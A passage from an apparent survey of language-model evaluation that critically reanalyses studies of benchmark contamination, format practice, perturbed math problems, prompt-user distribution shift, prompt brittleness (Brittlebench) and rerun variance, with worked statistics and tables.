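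*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the highest-ranked documents resembled the examples only moderately, so the method doesn't rely on finding copies of the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practices as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but argue that the practices make comparisons misleading. Because outsiders can't measure how much practice a model has had, the researchers propose giving every model plenty of the same practice before comparing scores. They did this with 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For MMLU, they trained each model for three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems.

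They divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after it, when developers' reports began to mention these practices. Newer models often have more training behind them, so the comparison has to hold computing power constant. The usual estimate of the number of operations in pretraining is C = 6 × parameters × tokens. This gives 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama-2-70B (70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens) and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens), so the two count as similar despite their sizes. They then fitted the equation

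A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches cₑ and then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute.

Before the extra practice, θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. After the practice, it was half a point on each, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer models gained little from the practice, while the older ones gained a lot, some rising more than ten points from chance level.

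The adjustment also changed the ranking on MMLU, where models moved by an average of 4.8 places and one moved by 16. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed about the same line. Compute still mattered a great deal, since the equation explained over 90% of the variation in accuracy before and after the adjustment.

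### Format practice or leaked questions?

Newer models might also have done better because they had seen the MMLU questions. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the scoring method and left the questions alone. These are the gaps between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Letter scoring | Letter scoring after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
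| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. (The MMLU figure there differs slightly from the 7.3 above because it comes from a separate fit.) A model that had memorised the questions and answers should also do better under cloze scoring, because it would assign the correct text an especially high probability. The gains appear only when the model has to choose a letter, which is good evidence that they come from practice with the format.

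They also reproduced the newer models' advantage by giving some of the older models practice. These models beat the unpractised originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After further practice for both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models score no better than chance, and accuracy begins to rise only at a certain scale. This pattern, known as emergence, makes it hard to predict the results of large models from those of small ones. In the older models, MMLU accuracy rose above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, it rose above chance at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less compute. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. The same shift occurred on GSM8K, but only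 with more examples.

The sudden rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score instead of accuracy. The Brier score gives credit when the right answer becomes more probable, even if it isn't yet the top choice. Accuracy doesn't, and other researchers had attributed emergence to this all-or-nothing scoring. ARC and HellaSwag showed a sudden rise when models answered with letters, but not with cloze scoring. At least on these benchmarks, part of what seemed to emerge with scale was the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

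### What the adjustment can't separate

The main difficulty is that a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems learns some mathematics as well as how to lay out an answer to GSM8K. If the newer models had already learned that mathematics in pretraining, they were better at it, and the adjustment removes a real difference by teaching the other models the same material. This is less of a problem for MMLU, because 30 million tokens of practice questions can add only a little to the knowledge from pretraining, and because cloze scoring removes the gap without any practice. The MMLU result therefore supports an instruction-format discrepancy as the cause, but the GSM8K result, which has no comparable check, could equally reflect different exposure to mathematics.

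An estimated gap near zero also does not rule out a real difference. In a related analysis, the newer models' remaining advantage on GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a lead of about 6 points for either the newer or the older models. The MMLU estimate is more precise, at −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9.

The practice material also has to suit the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, practice reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4, and the lead remained significant. The practice questions mostly had four options, so the models had rarely practiced answering with a letter beyond D. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reduced the test questions to four options each, practice cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. On the hardest problems in MATH, the lead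 fell only from 1.6 points to 1.3.

Differences in practice still affected comparisons between models after instruction tuning. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer ones led the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K at equal compute. Practice with the question format reduced these leads to 0.1 and 2.7 points. The newest models tested date from mid-2024, so the figures don't directly apply to current models.

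The unadjusted score may still be more relevant for someone choosing a model to use as it is, because they won't first fine-tune it on 100,000 questions. The adjusted score is more useful for choosing a base model to train further, or for judging whether a new pretraining method is better than an old one.

Fine-tuning the models for this adjustment also took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, and each benchmark needs suitable practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the training set with one example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This made the rankings of models on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, much more similar. Both methods work only for models that outsiders can fine-tune.

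## What happens when the questions or the users change?

When the questions change, a model's score can fall because its training did not cover the new questions or because they are harder. If a model scores 90% on school arithmetic and 60% on clinical calculations, the two scores alone don't show how much each cause contributes to the gap.

Researchers have tried three ways to separate them. One is to alter the old questions slightly, for instance by changing the numbers in a word problem, which should leave the difficulty as it was. Another is to write new questions and match their difficulty to the old ones. The last is to train a comparison model on the new kind of question and test both models on it. If the comparison model in the example scores 72% on clinical calculations, the drop of 30 points splits into

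90 − 60 = (90 − 72) + (72 − 60).

About 18 points then come from harder questions and 12 from the difference in training. This split is right only if the comparison model's clinical training was as thorough as the first model's training in school arithmetic. Otherwise, some of the 18 points are also due to training.

### The same problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems from the GSM8K test set and replaced the names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 versions of each problem, using rules to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number of people. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems.

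For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the altered sets. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers, and for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B the overall drop was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had seen the original problems in training, and that models imitate familiar solution steps instead of reasoning. The drop of "up to 65%" often quoted from this paper comes from a different test, which added an irrelevant clause to each problem.

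They also point to the variation among the altered sets, where Gemma-2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. But each set has only 100 problems. If a model had an 80% chance of solving any problem, its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would differ by about 18 points by chance alone. The gaps therefore show little more than that a model solves some versions of a problem and not others, as any model that makes occasional mistakes would.

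Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models and analysed it with a regression that allows each original problem its own difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ · altered + u.

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, "altered" is 1 for a changed problem and 0 for an original, and u is how easy that problem is for the model across all its versions. A negative β₁ means the alterations lower accuracy. The effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The other 12 may still have a small drop that 100 originals are too few to detect reliably.

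The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. Długosz and colleagues measured how much arithmetic a problem involves by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. A problem with the numbers 48 and 5 gets 1.68 + 0.70 = 2.38, and one with 480 and 5 gets 3.38, so each extra digit adds about 1. Once the regression included this measure, the effect of the alterations was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The difficulty of calculating with larger numbers probably explains part of the apparent failure to generalise.

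The drop also depended on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues tried four other versions of the solved examples, two in ordinary language and two in Python code. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the four, so a drop measured with one prompt may not be a stable property of the model. The lack of a significant drop does not always mean that a model did well, though. Llama-3-8B, one of the five, did much worse overall with the new ordinary-language prompts and often returned an empty answer.

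Some altered copies are deliberately harder. Math-Perturb Hard changes competition problems so that the usual method of solution no longer works. Munjal and colleagues report that, under one scoring program, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B fell from 78.0% on the standard problems to 39.8% on the altered ones. Under a second program, it fell from 84.4% to 68.1%, less than half as much. Neither result shows how much of the fall came from reliance on memorised methods and how much from the extra difficulty.

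### Do newer models still show the drop?

The clearest test of a newer model is in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026), which tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions. In 18 pairs the model got only the original right, and in 5 it got only the altered version right. McNemar's test gives (18 − 5)² / 23 = 7.3, which would be significant if the pairs were independent. But they all came from the same 100 originals, so one awkward problem could account for several of the 18. Having the model write Python code did not reduce the drop, which was 1.7 points with a single program and 1.4 with code written step by step.

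*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drops. Its program uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to express a problem as a formula. The program then picks new values, recalculates the answer from the formula and edits the text to match. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the altered version, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, or 30 + 30/5 = 36.

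They altered only problems that GPT-OSS had already solved, and kept the 732 GSM8K problems, out of 1,885, that passed their automatic checks. The drops they report count down from 100%. This baseline is right for GPT-OSS, but the other two models had not solved all of the originals. The last column estimates the drop from each model's own baseline:

| Model | 2,000 original problems | 732 altered problems | Reported drop | Estimated drop |
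|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points | at most 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points | 1.3 to 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points | 6.0 to 12.1 |

The estimates follow from the number of originals each model solved. GPT-OSS solved 1,885 and failed on 115. Gemma 4 solved 1,627, and at most 115 of those can be ones GPT-OSS failed on, so Gemma 4 solved between 1,512 and 1,627 of GPT-OSS's 1,885, or 80.2% to 86.3%. Subtracting 74.2% from both percentages gives the range in the table.

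This assumes that the 732 problems were typical of the 1,885. They may have been easier, since the program had to be able to rewrite them safely. If so, the true drops would be larger. Results on MAWPS, a collection of shorter word problems, give some reason to suspect that the rewritten problems were easier. DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.6% of the altered MAWPS problems but at most 92.2% of the originals from which the program made them.

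GPT-OSS has a different problem. Choosing only the questions a model got right includes some lucky answers, so the model might miss a few on a second attempt even if nothing changed. Barker and colleagues also warn that some long replies were cut off or hard to read, and that automatic checks can miss a mismatch between the new text and the new answer. On MAWPS and MultiArith, another set of short problems, no reported drop exceeded 3.4 points.

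Newer models therefore still seem to lose some accuracy when the numbers in GSM8K problems change, but probably much less than the reported 12 to 26 points. The loss was about one point in Kutakh's direct comparison. Neither paper tested the leading models of late 2026.

### New questions in the old style

Altered copies still resemble questions that a model may have memorised. GSM1k avoids this by using newly written problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that at least 21 models scored no more than 2 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.8% on GSM8K and 89.5% on GSM1k, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 91.4% and 90.0%. Memorised test questions can't have contributed much to these models' GSM8K scores.

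A model can do well on an old benchmark without memorising it, however, if the questions contain accidental clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied this with tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed all the nouns and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 · (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance).

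If a model falls from 90% to 70% on a three-way choice, R is about 65. On MNLI, a widely used three-way benchmark, R was between 36 and 72 for every system that answered without reasoning first. On ANLI, a benchmark of questions written to fool models, it was between 14 and 29.

Models might do better on MNLI because it was in their training data, or because its writers left clues, such as a "not" in many of the contradictions. To find out which, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. Most used sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026, too late to be in any of the models' training data. Two language models wrote second sentences to pair with them, either in MNLI's style or with instructions to avoid the best-known clues, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. All eight language models tested retained more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style than on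 those written to avoid clues, which suggests that they do better on MNLI because of the clues rather than memory.

Writers of matched questions who imitate a benchmark closely can reproduce its clues along with its difficulty, and a model that relies on those clues will show no drop. A model's small gap on GSM1k is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show how that model would do on arithmetic problems written in another style.

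### Medical calculations and the missing examples

Munjal and colleagues tested whether the gains from instruction tuning carry over to another domain, using MedCalc, a benchmark of about 1,000 clinical calculations. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the base model beat its tuned version in six of eight pairs. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the gains do not reliably persist under distribution shift.

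The gap on GSM8K described earlier makes a domain effect doubtful. The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points, for the four largest pairs. It leaves out the smaller pairs because some of their results look like copying errors. For instance, two base models from different developers have identical MedCalc scores in six of seven categories.

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, one example |
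|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −9.9 | −2.9 |
| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | −6.8 | −19.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +2.8 | −4.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 | −14.6 |

Without examples, the tuned models trailed by far more on GSM8K's school arithmetic, a familiar subject for them, than on MedCalc. We would expect the opposite if the medical domain were the cause. Eight examples closed most of the gap on GSM8K, but Munjal and colleagues tried only one example on MedCalc, and seven of the eight tuned models still trailed there.

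The GSM8K scores from prompts without examples are also too strange to reflect ability. The tuned version of Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, solved 67.6% of the problems, while the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, solved 84.8%. The prompt or the way answers were read probably lowered the larger models' scores. The tuned models had to reply in JSON, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text.

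The two sides did not get equally useful attempts either. A question counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Each base model began its attempts with 20 different first tokens. The tuned models sampled theirs at a temperature of 0.05, a setting at which a model nearly always picks the likeliest token, so many of the 20 attempts were probably almost the same. This can make an enormous difference. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

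1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88,

while 20 identical attempts succeed with probability 0.10. The base Qwen3-0.6B scored 93.3% on MedCalc's diagnosis questions, more than the base Qwen3-14B, which would be odd for a test of medical skill but less so if varied attempts often hit on the answer by luck.

The comparison is therefore better evidence that the prompt and test procedure affect results than that the domain does. A fair test would use the same number of examples and the same method of generating attempts for both versions of each model on both benchmarks.

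### Prompts from other times, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum used comparison models to study changes in the people who write the prompts. Their framework, LENS, draws on WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. They kept 479,000 English first prompts with the replies, and divided them in three ways:

| Split | Groups | Train-and-test settings |
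|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 equal periods, from April 2023 to May 2024 | 64 |
| Users | 8 groups, by when a user first appeared and how often they wrote | 56 |
| Place | 9 cities, states or regions, such as Tokyo and California | 72 |

In each of the 192 settings, they trained a model on prompts from one group and tested it on 100 prompts from another. For example, a model trained on Tokyo's prompts answered prompts from California, and so did a comparison model trained on other Californian prompts. GPT-4o then chose the better of the two replies or declared a tie. They trained three base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama3-8B) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

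To measure how far the prompts had shifted, Seegmiller and Preum relied mainly on MAUVE, a score originally designed to compare machine-written text with human text. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the method sorts these into clusters. The two groups of prompts then become two distributions over clusters, P and Q, which MAUVE compares with mixtures of both:

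R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose prompts fall into two clusters, and the first contains half of the old prompts and 90% of the new ones. An equal mixture of the old and new distributions (λ = 0.5) has 70% in the first cluster. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, is 0.09 from the old distribution to the mixture and 0.12 from the new one to the mixture. MAUVE repeats this calculation for many values of λ and combines the results into one number, which is 1 if the old and new distributions are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap.

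The averages over the three base models were:

| Split | MAUVE | Lost to comparison model | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random halves | 0.96 | not tested | | |

The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the mean of 44%, 87% and 88%. It measures how often the shifted model lost a comparison, not how far its accuracy or quality fell. If a judge rated the comparison model's reply 7.1 out of 10 and the shifted model's reply 7.0 on every prompt, the loss rate would be 100%, though users would barely notice the difference.

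For the time splits, the win rate matters as well as the loss rate. The shifted models lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, a modest disadvantage that grew with the delay. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on prompts up to month 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30%.

### A small shift with heavy losses

Puzzlingly, the models lost about twice as often across user groups as across time periods, and almost never won, even though the user groups' prompts differed less by MAUVE. For example, Tokyo's prompts were unusually similar to California's, with a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for the time splits. Yet the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons there, compared with 44% for the time splits.

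This is partly because the comparison models differ between the splits. For the user and place splits, the comparison model trained only on prompts from the target group, while the other model trained on none from that group. For the time splits, the comparison model trained on every month through the test month, including the months the other model trained on. If one model used months 0 to 2 and the comparison model used months 0 to 5, half of the comparison model's prompts came from the shared months and only a sixth from the test month. This overlap made the two models more alike, so the time splits probably understate the advantage of training on current prompts.

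Better training data in some groups can't explain the lopsided results, because every pair of user groups was tested in both directions. If one group's data produced better models, those models would also beat the comparison models on other groups' prompts, and the win rate would be high in many settings. It averaged only 2%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the model trained on the target group had the advantage.

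That advantage may come from individual people more than from groups. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but their examples include a template for writing very short replies to messages, which they found several times while reading heavy users' prompts. Two of their examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports and could well come from the same person. LENS keeps test prompts out of the training data, but the training data can include other prompts from the same users, so a comparison model can learn from near copies of the test prompts. A stricter test would put all of each user's prompts in either the training data or the test data.

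Language may contribute to the differences between places. The data are supposed to contain only English prompts, but one of the Paris examples is in French. One example doesn't show how common French prompts are, but if the Paris data contain many, a model trained on those data would have an advantage on French prompts that has little to do with regional habits.

The judge, GPT-4o, may also have introduced error. Its prompt labels the replies A and B and includes an instruction to ignore their order, but Seegmiller and Preum do not report swapping them. A fixed order could give one side an advantage. But it can hardly explain a result of 88 to 1, because the same judge's result for the time splits was 44 to 37. Seegmiller and Preum also measured MAUVE for 72 random pairs of samples but give no loss rate for models trained on such samples, which would show how often one model beats another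 without any shift.

The evidence for the home advantage in LENS is therefore good for small models trained on 5,000 or 10,000 prompts, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. These models are also a poor guide to large commercial models, which are trained on far more varied instructions.

Even a reliable estimate would not separate the effect of distribution shift from that of instruction-format discrepancies. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts for each split and found that later prompts tended to be longer and to give explicit instructions about layout, so the comparison model learns new phrasing along with new requests.

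## How much of the variation comes from the prompt and how much from the question?

Most of the experiments so far changed either the prompt or the questions. If researchers give a model many questions, each in several prompts, they can use simple arithmetic on the table of right and wrong answers to divide the variation between questions and prompts. *Brittlebench*, which a team led by Meta published in March 2026 and revised in October, does this for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

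### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gets item i right under prompt j and 0 if it gets it wrong. Let aᵢ be the average for item i over all prompts, and p the average over the whole table. Then

Yᵢⱼ − p = (aᵢ − p) + (Yᵢⱼ − aᵢ).

The first bracket measures how much easier or harder the item is than the average item. The second measures how far the result under this prompt is from the item's own average. Squaring both sides and averaging over the table produces the squares of the two brackets and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the differences from an item's average add up to zero for every item. This leaves

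total variance = variance of the item averages + average variance within items.

The brittleness score is the within-item part divided by the total. The Meta team calculates a model's score by adding up each part over all benchmarks before dividing, and a benchmark's score by adding up each part over all models.

Here is an example with four items and three formats:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Item average | Variance within item |
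|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

The item averages have a variance of 0.139, and the last column has an average of 0.111. These two numbers add up to 0.25, the variance of any table that is half ones and half zeros. The brittleness score is 0.111 / 0.25 = 44%, even though every format gives the same overall benchmark score.

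Now suppose the model gets items 2 and 3 right under formats 1 and 2 and wrong under format 3. The three scores become 75%, 75% and 25%. The prompt part is still 0.111, and the brittleness score rises only from 44% to 46%. The brittleness score therefore doesn't distinguish flips that cancel out from flips that lower accuracy.

When the brittleness score is high, most of the flips usually cancel out. If a model scored 60% under half of the prompts and 50% under the other half, that difference would contribute only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance, or 1% of the total. A model can therefore have a brittleness score of 50% even though its accuracy changes by only a few points.

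It is easier to picture the prompt part as a rate of disagreement. With J prompts, the share of items on which two different prompts disagree, averaged over all pairs, is

D = 2J / (J − 1) × prompt part.

This is a third of the items in both examples. For a model tested with 16 prompts that has 80% accuracy and a brittleness score of 25%, it is about 9%.

Real benchmarks with the same average score can also differ in how much results vary within each question and how much they vary between questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, describes two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%: answering questions about small tables and judging whether a logical argument is valid. The models' results on the table task varied less within each question, but more from one question to another, than their results on the logic task.

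### Fifteen changes to the prompt

The main results in *Brittlebench* come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA (logical reasoning). A smaller test with two of the open models adds HumanEval and GSM8K.

The Meta team made 15 changes to the multiple-choice prompts, in four groups:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing function words, split or merged words, and extra spaces. By default, each word has a 50% chance of a typo.
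- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question in one of three ways.

GPT-5 reviewed 2,400 samples of the four kinds of word-level change most likely to alter a question's meaning and found only five in which the change had affected information needed for the answer.

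These are some of the losses in accuracy without solved examples, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. A minus sign means that accuracy rose:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding with quotation marks | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
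| Padding with line breaks | −1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| Persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| Worst change in each group, averaged | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| All 15 changes, averaged | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The paper's main table reports the loss from the worst change in each group, which makes models look more fragile than they are under a typical change. Llama-3.1-8B loses 11.5 points on average by that measure, but 4.7 points over all 15 changes. The averages are also uncertain because they cover only six benchmarks. When the Meta team resampled the benchmarks, the interval for GPT-5's worst word-level loss ran from 4 to 17 points.

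Typos lowered every model's accuracy by several points, while paraphrases had little effect except on GPT-5. One possible reason for the small effect is that a language model wrote the paraphrases, and its standardised wording may be easy for other models to process.

GPT-5, run with minimal thinking, scored 74.0% on the original prompts and between 73.2% and 74.8% with padding. Under ten other changes, from a space beside a punctuation mark to a complete rewording, it scored between 68.3% and 70.4%. Because such different changes lowered the score by similar amounts, a common cause, perhaps a difference in how those prompts were run, seems more likely than ten separate weaknesses.

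Some of the open models' losses are probably scoring errors. In the revised version, the models could reason freely but then had to put their answer between two markers so that a program could find it. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below chance. A model that misunderstood every question should still score near chance, so many of Llama's replies probably contained no answer the program could read.

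The same problem may affect GSM8K, where Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.8% on the original prompts, while the older Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 91.4% in the GSM1k study. Adding context raised the newer model's score to 65.6%, which may only mean that more of its answers became readable. The cause of the failures is clearer on HumanEval, where word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because it copied errors from the prompt into its code. A variable name with a space in the middle makes a program fail even if the logic is right.

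A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models traded places, which lowers Spearman's correlation with the original ranking only to 0.94. When the prompts contained no solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for changes to spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. In the March version, the three weakest open models scored within two points of one another on the original prompts, so a small shift in scores could easily reorder them.

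### Prompt shares by model and benchmark

The brittleness score was about 50% for most of the open models, large and small, and above 25% for the two commercial models. It was above 50% for MMLU and GPQA. On ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA, most of the variance came from differences between questions.

The Meta team attributes the high brittleness scores on MMLU and GPQA to saturation. Once models know most of what a benchmark tests, they consistently get few items wrong, and sensitivity to the prompt makes up more of the remaining variation. For example, a model that could answer every item but slipped at random on 5% of the prompts would be right 95% of the time. With 16 prompts per item (the original and 15 altered versions), its expected brittleness score would still be about 94%.

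But a model that guessed at random every time would also have an expected brittleness score of about 94%. This may be the better explanation for GPQA, whose graduate-level questions are hard for small open models. Saturation also doesn't explain why ARC falls on the other side, since ARC is a much easier science test and should be closer to saturation than GPQA.

The scoring method probably matters too. In human-marked answers on GPQA Diamond, Hua and colleagues found a level of agreement between templates that corresponds to a brittleness score of about 30%. They used one model and milder changes, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from scoring.

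Typos and missing words damage the question's text and would slow a human reader too, so they aren't format changes in the narrow sense. Padding and extra spaces are closer to what Sclar and colleagues varied. The published brittleness scores combine all of these, so they can't show how much of the variance comes from format alone.

### Does reasoning first make a model steadier?

The Meta team also tested whether chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, makes Claude Opus 4.5 less sensitive. The test used typos, missing function words and extra spaces:

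| | Original prompts | Changed prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Reasoning first | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning before answering made the model more accurate but hardly less sensitive to damage in the prompt. The loss was 0.41 points smaller with reasoning, a statistically significant but small difference. Because the model also made fewer errors to begin with when it reasoned, errors rose by almost the same proportion, 34% with reasoning and 35% for direct answers.

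This may be partly because the damage also affects the reasoning. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated the reasoning on changed prompts about two points lower out of 100, and higher-rated reasoning was more often followed by a correct answer. The accuracy figures exclude questions for which the program could not extract an answer, so they are weak evidence of whether reasoning makes replies easier or harder to score.

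### Variation when nothing changes

The split into two parts assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If it doesn't, the total has a third part:

total variance = item part + prompt part + rerun part.

*Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once, so it cannot separate the last two. Its appendix therefore treats the part of the variation it attributes to prompts as an upper bound. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use LLM judges, runs everything three times because a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

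In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the variance can come from rerunning the same prompt. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, running each of two prompts five times. With the prompt unchanged, differences between problems accounted for about 74% of the variance for the median model (an intraclass correlation of 0.744), and reruns accounted for the other 26%.

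Suppose a researcher ran such a model once on each of 16 copies of the same prompt and treated the copies as different formats. The expected brittleness score would be 24%, which is close to the lower end of the commercial models' scores in *Brittlebench*.

For those models, the actual variation from rerunning the same prompt is probably smaller. Zhou and colleagues asked for whole programs and generally used a temperature of 0.3, which allows some randomness. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5 only had to choose a letter, at a temperature of zero. Even then, identical prompts may produce different answers. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) found that scores varied about as much between runs at a temperature of zero as at 0.7, and suggests that the provider's computing infrastructure or randomness in the reasoning procedure could be responsible.

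*ReasonBENCH* covers six tasks, including HumanEval, the writing of sonnets and questions that require combining several documents. Potatmitis and colleagues tested ten reasoning procedures with one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and also compared 12 models with the same simple prompting setup. They ran each combination 30 times, then divided the variance among its sources:

| Source of variance | Comparing procedures | Comparing models |
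|---|---|---|
| Repeat effects | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Token usage | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Unexplained | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| Tasks, systems, items and their interactions | 68.3% | 71.9% |

The repeat effect of about 1% measures only whether a whole run scored higher or lower than the others, so its small size doesn't mean that reruns hardly matter. If a model gains one item and loses another on the second run, the run's score stays the same, and the two flips are counted in the unexplained variation. Because the analysis already accounts for how well each system usually does on each item, the unexplained variation should mostly be the same system getting different results on the same item in different runs. This unexplained quarter is also close to the 26% that Zhou and colleagues attribute to reruns, although the tasks are different.

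Small differences between runs can still change the result of a close comparison. On the questions that require several documents, the best reasoning procedure beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs.

Better prompts did not reduce this variation. When Potatmitis and colleagues clarified the prompts and improved the program that reads the answers, average scores rose for all ten procedures, but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide. Bad prompts and model instability can therefore be separate problems.

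### Why one study reports half and another 3%

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variance in more detail, and its result seems to contradict *Brittlebench*. On MMLU, everything involving the prompt accounts for only 2.7% of the variance. Messing tested 200 items with four prompt wordings, three models and three temperatures, repeating each combination eight times. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

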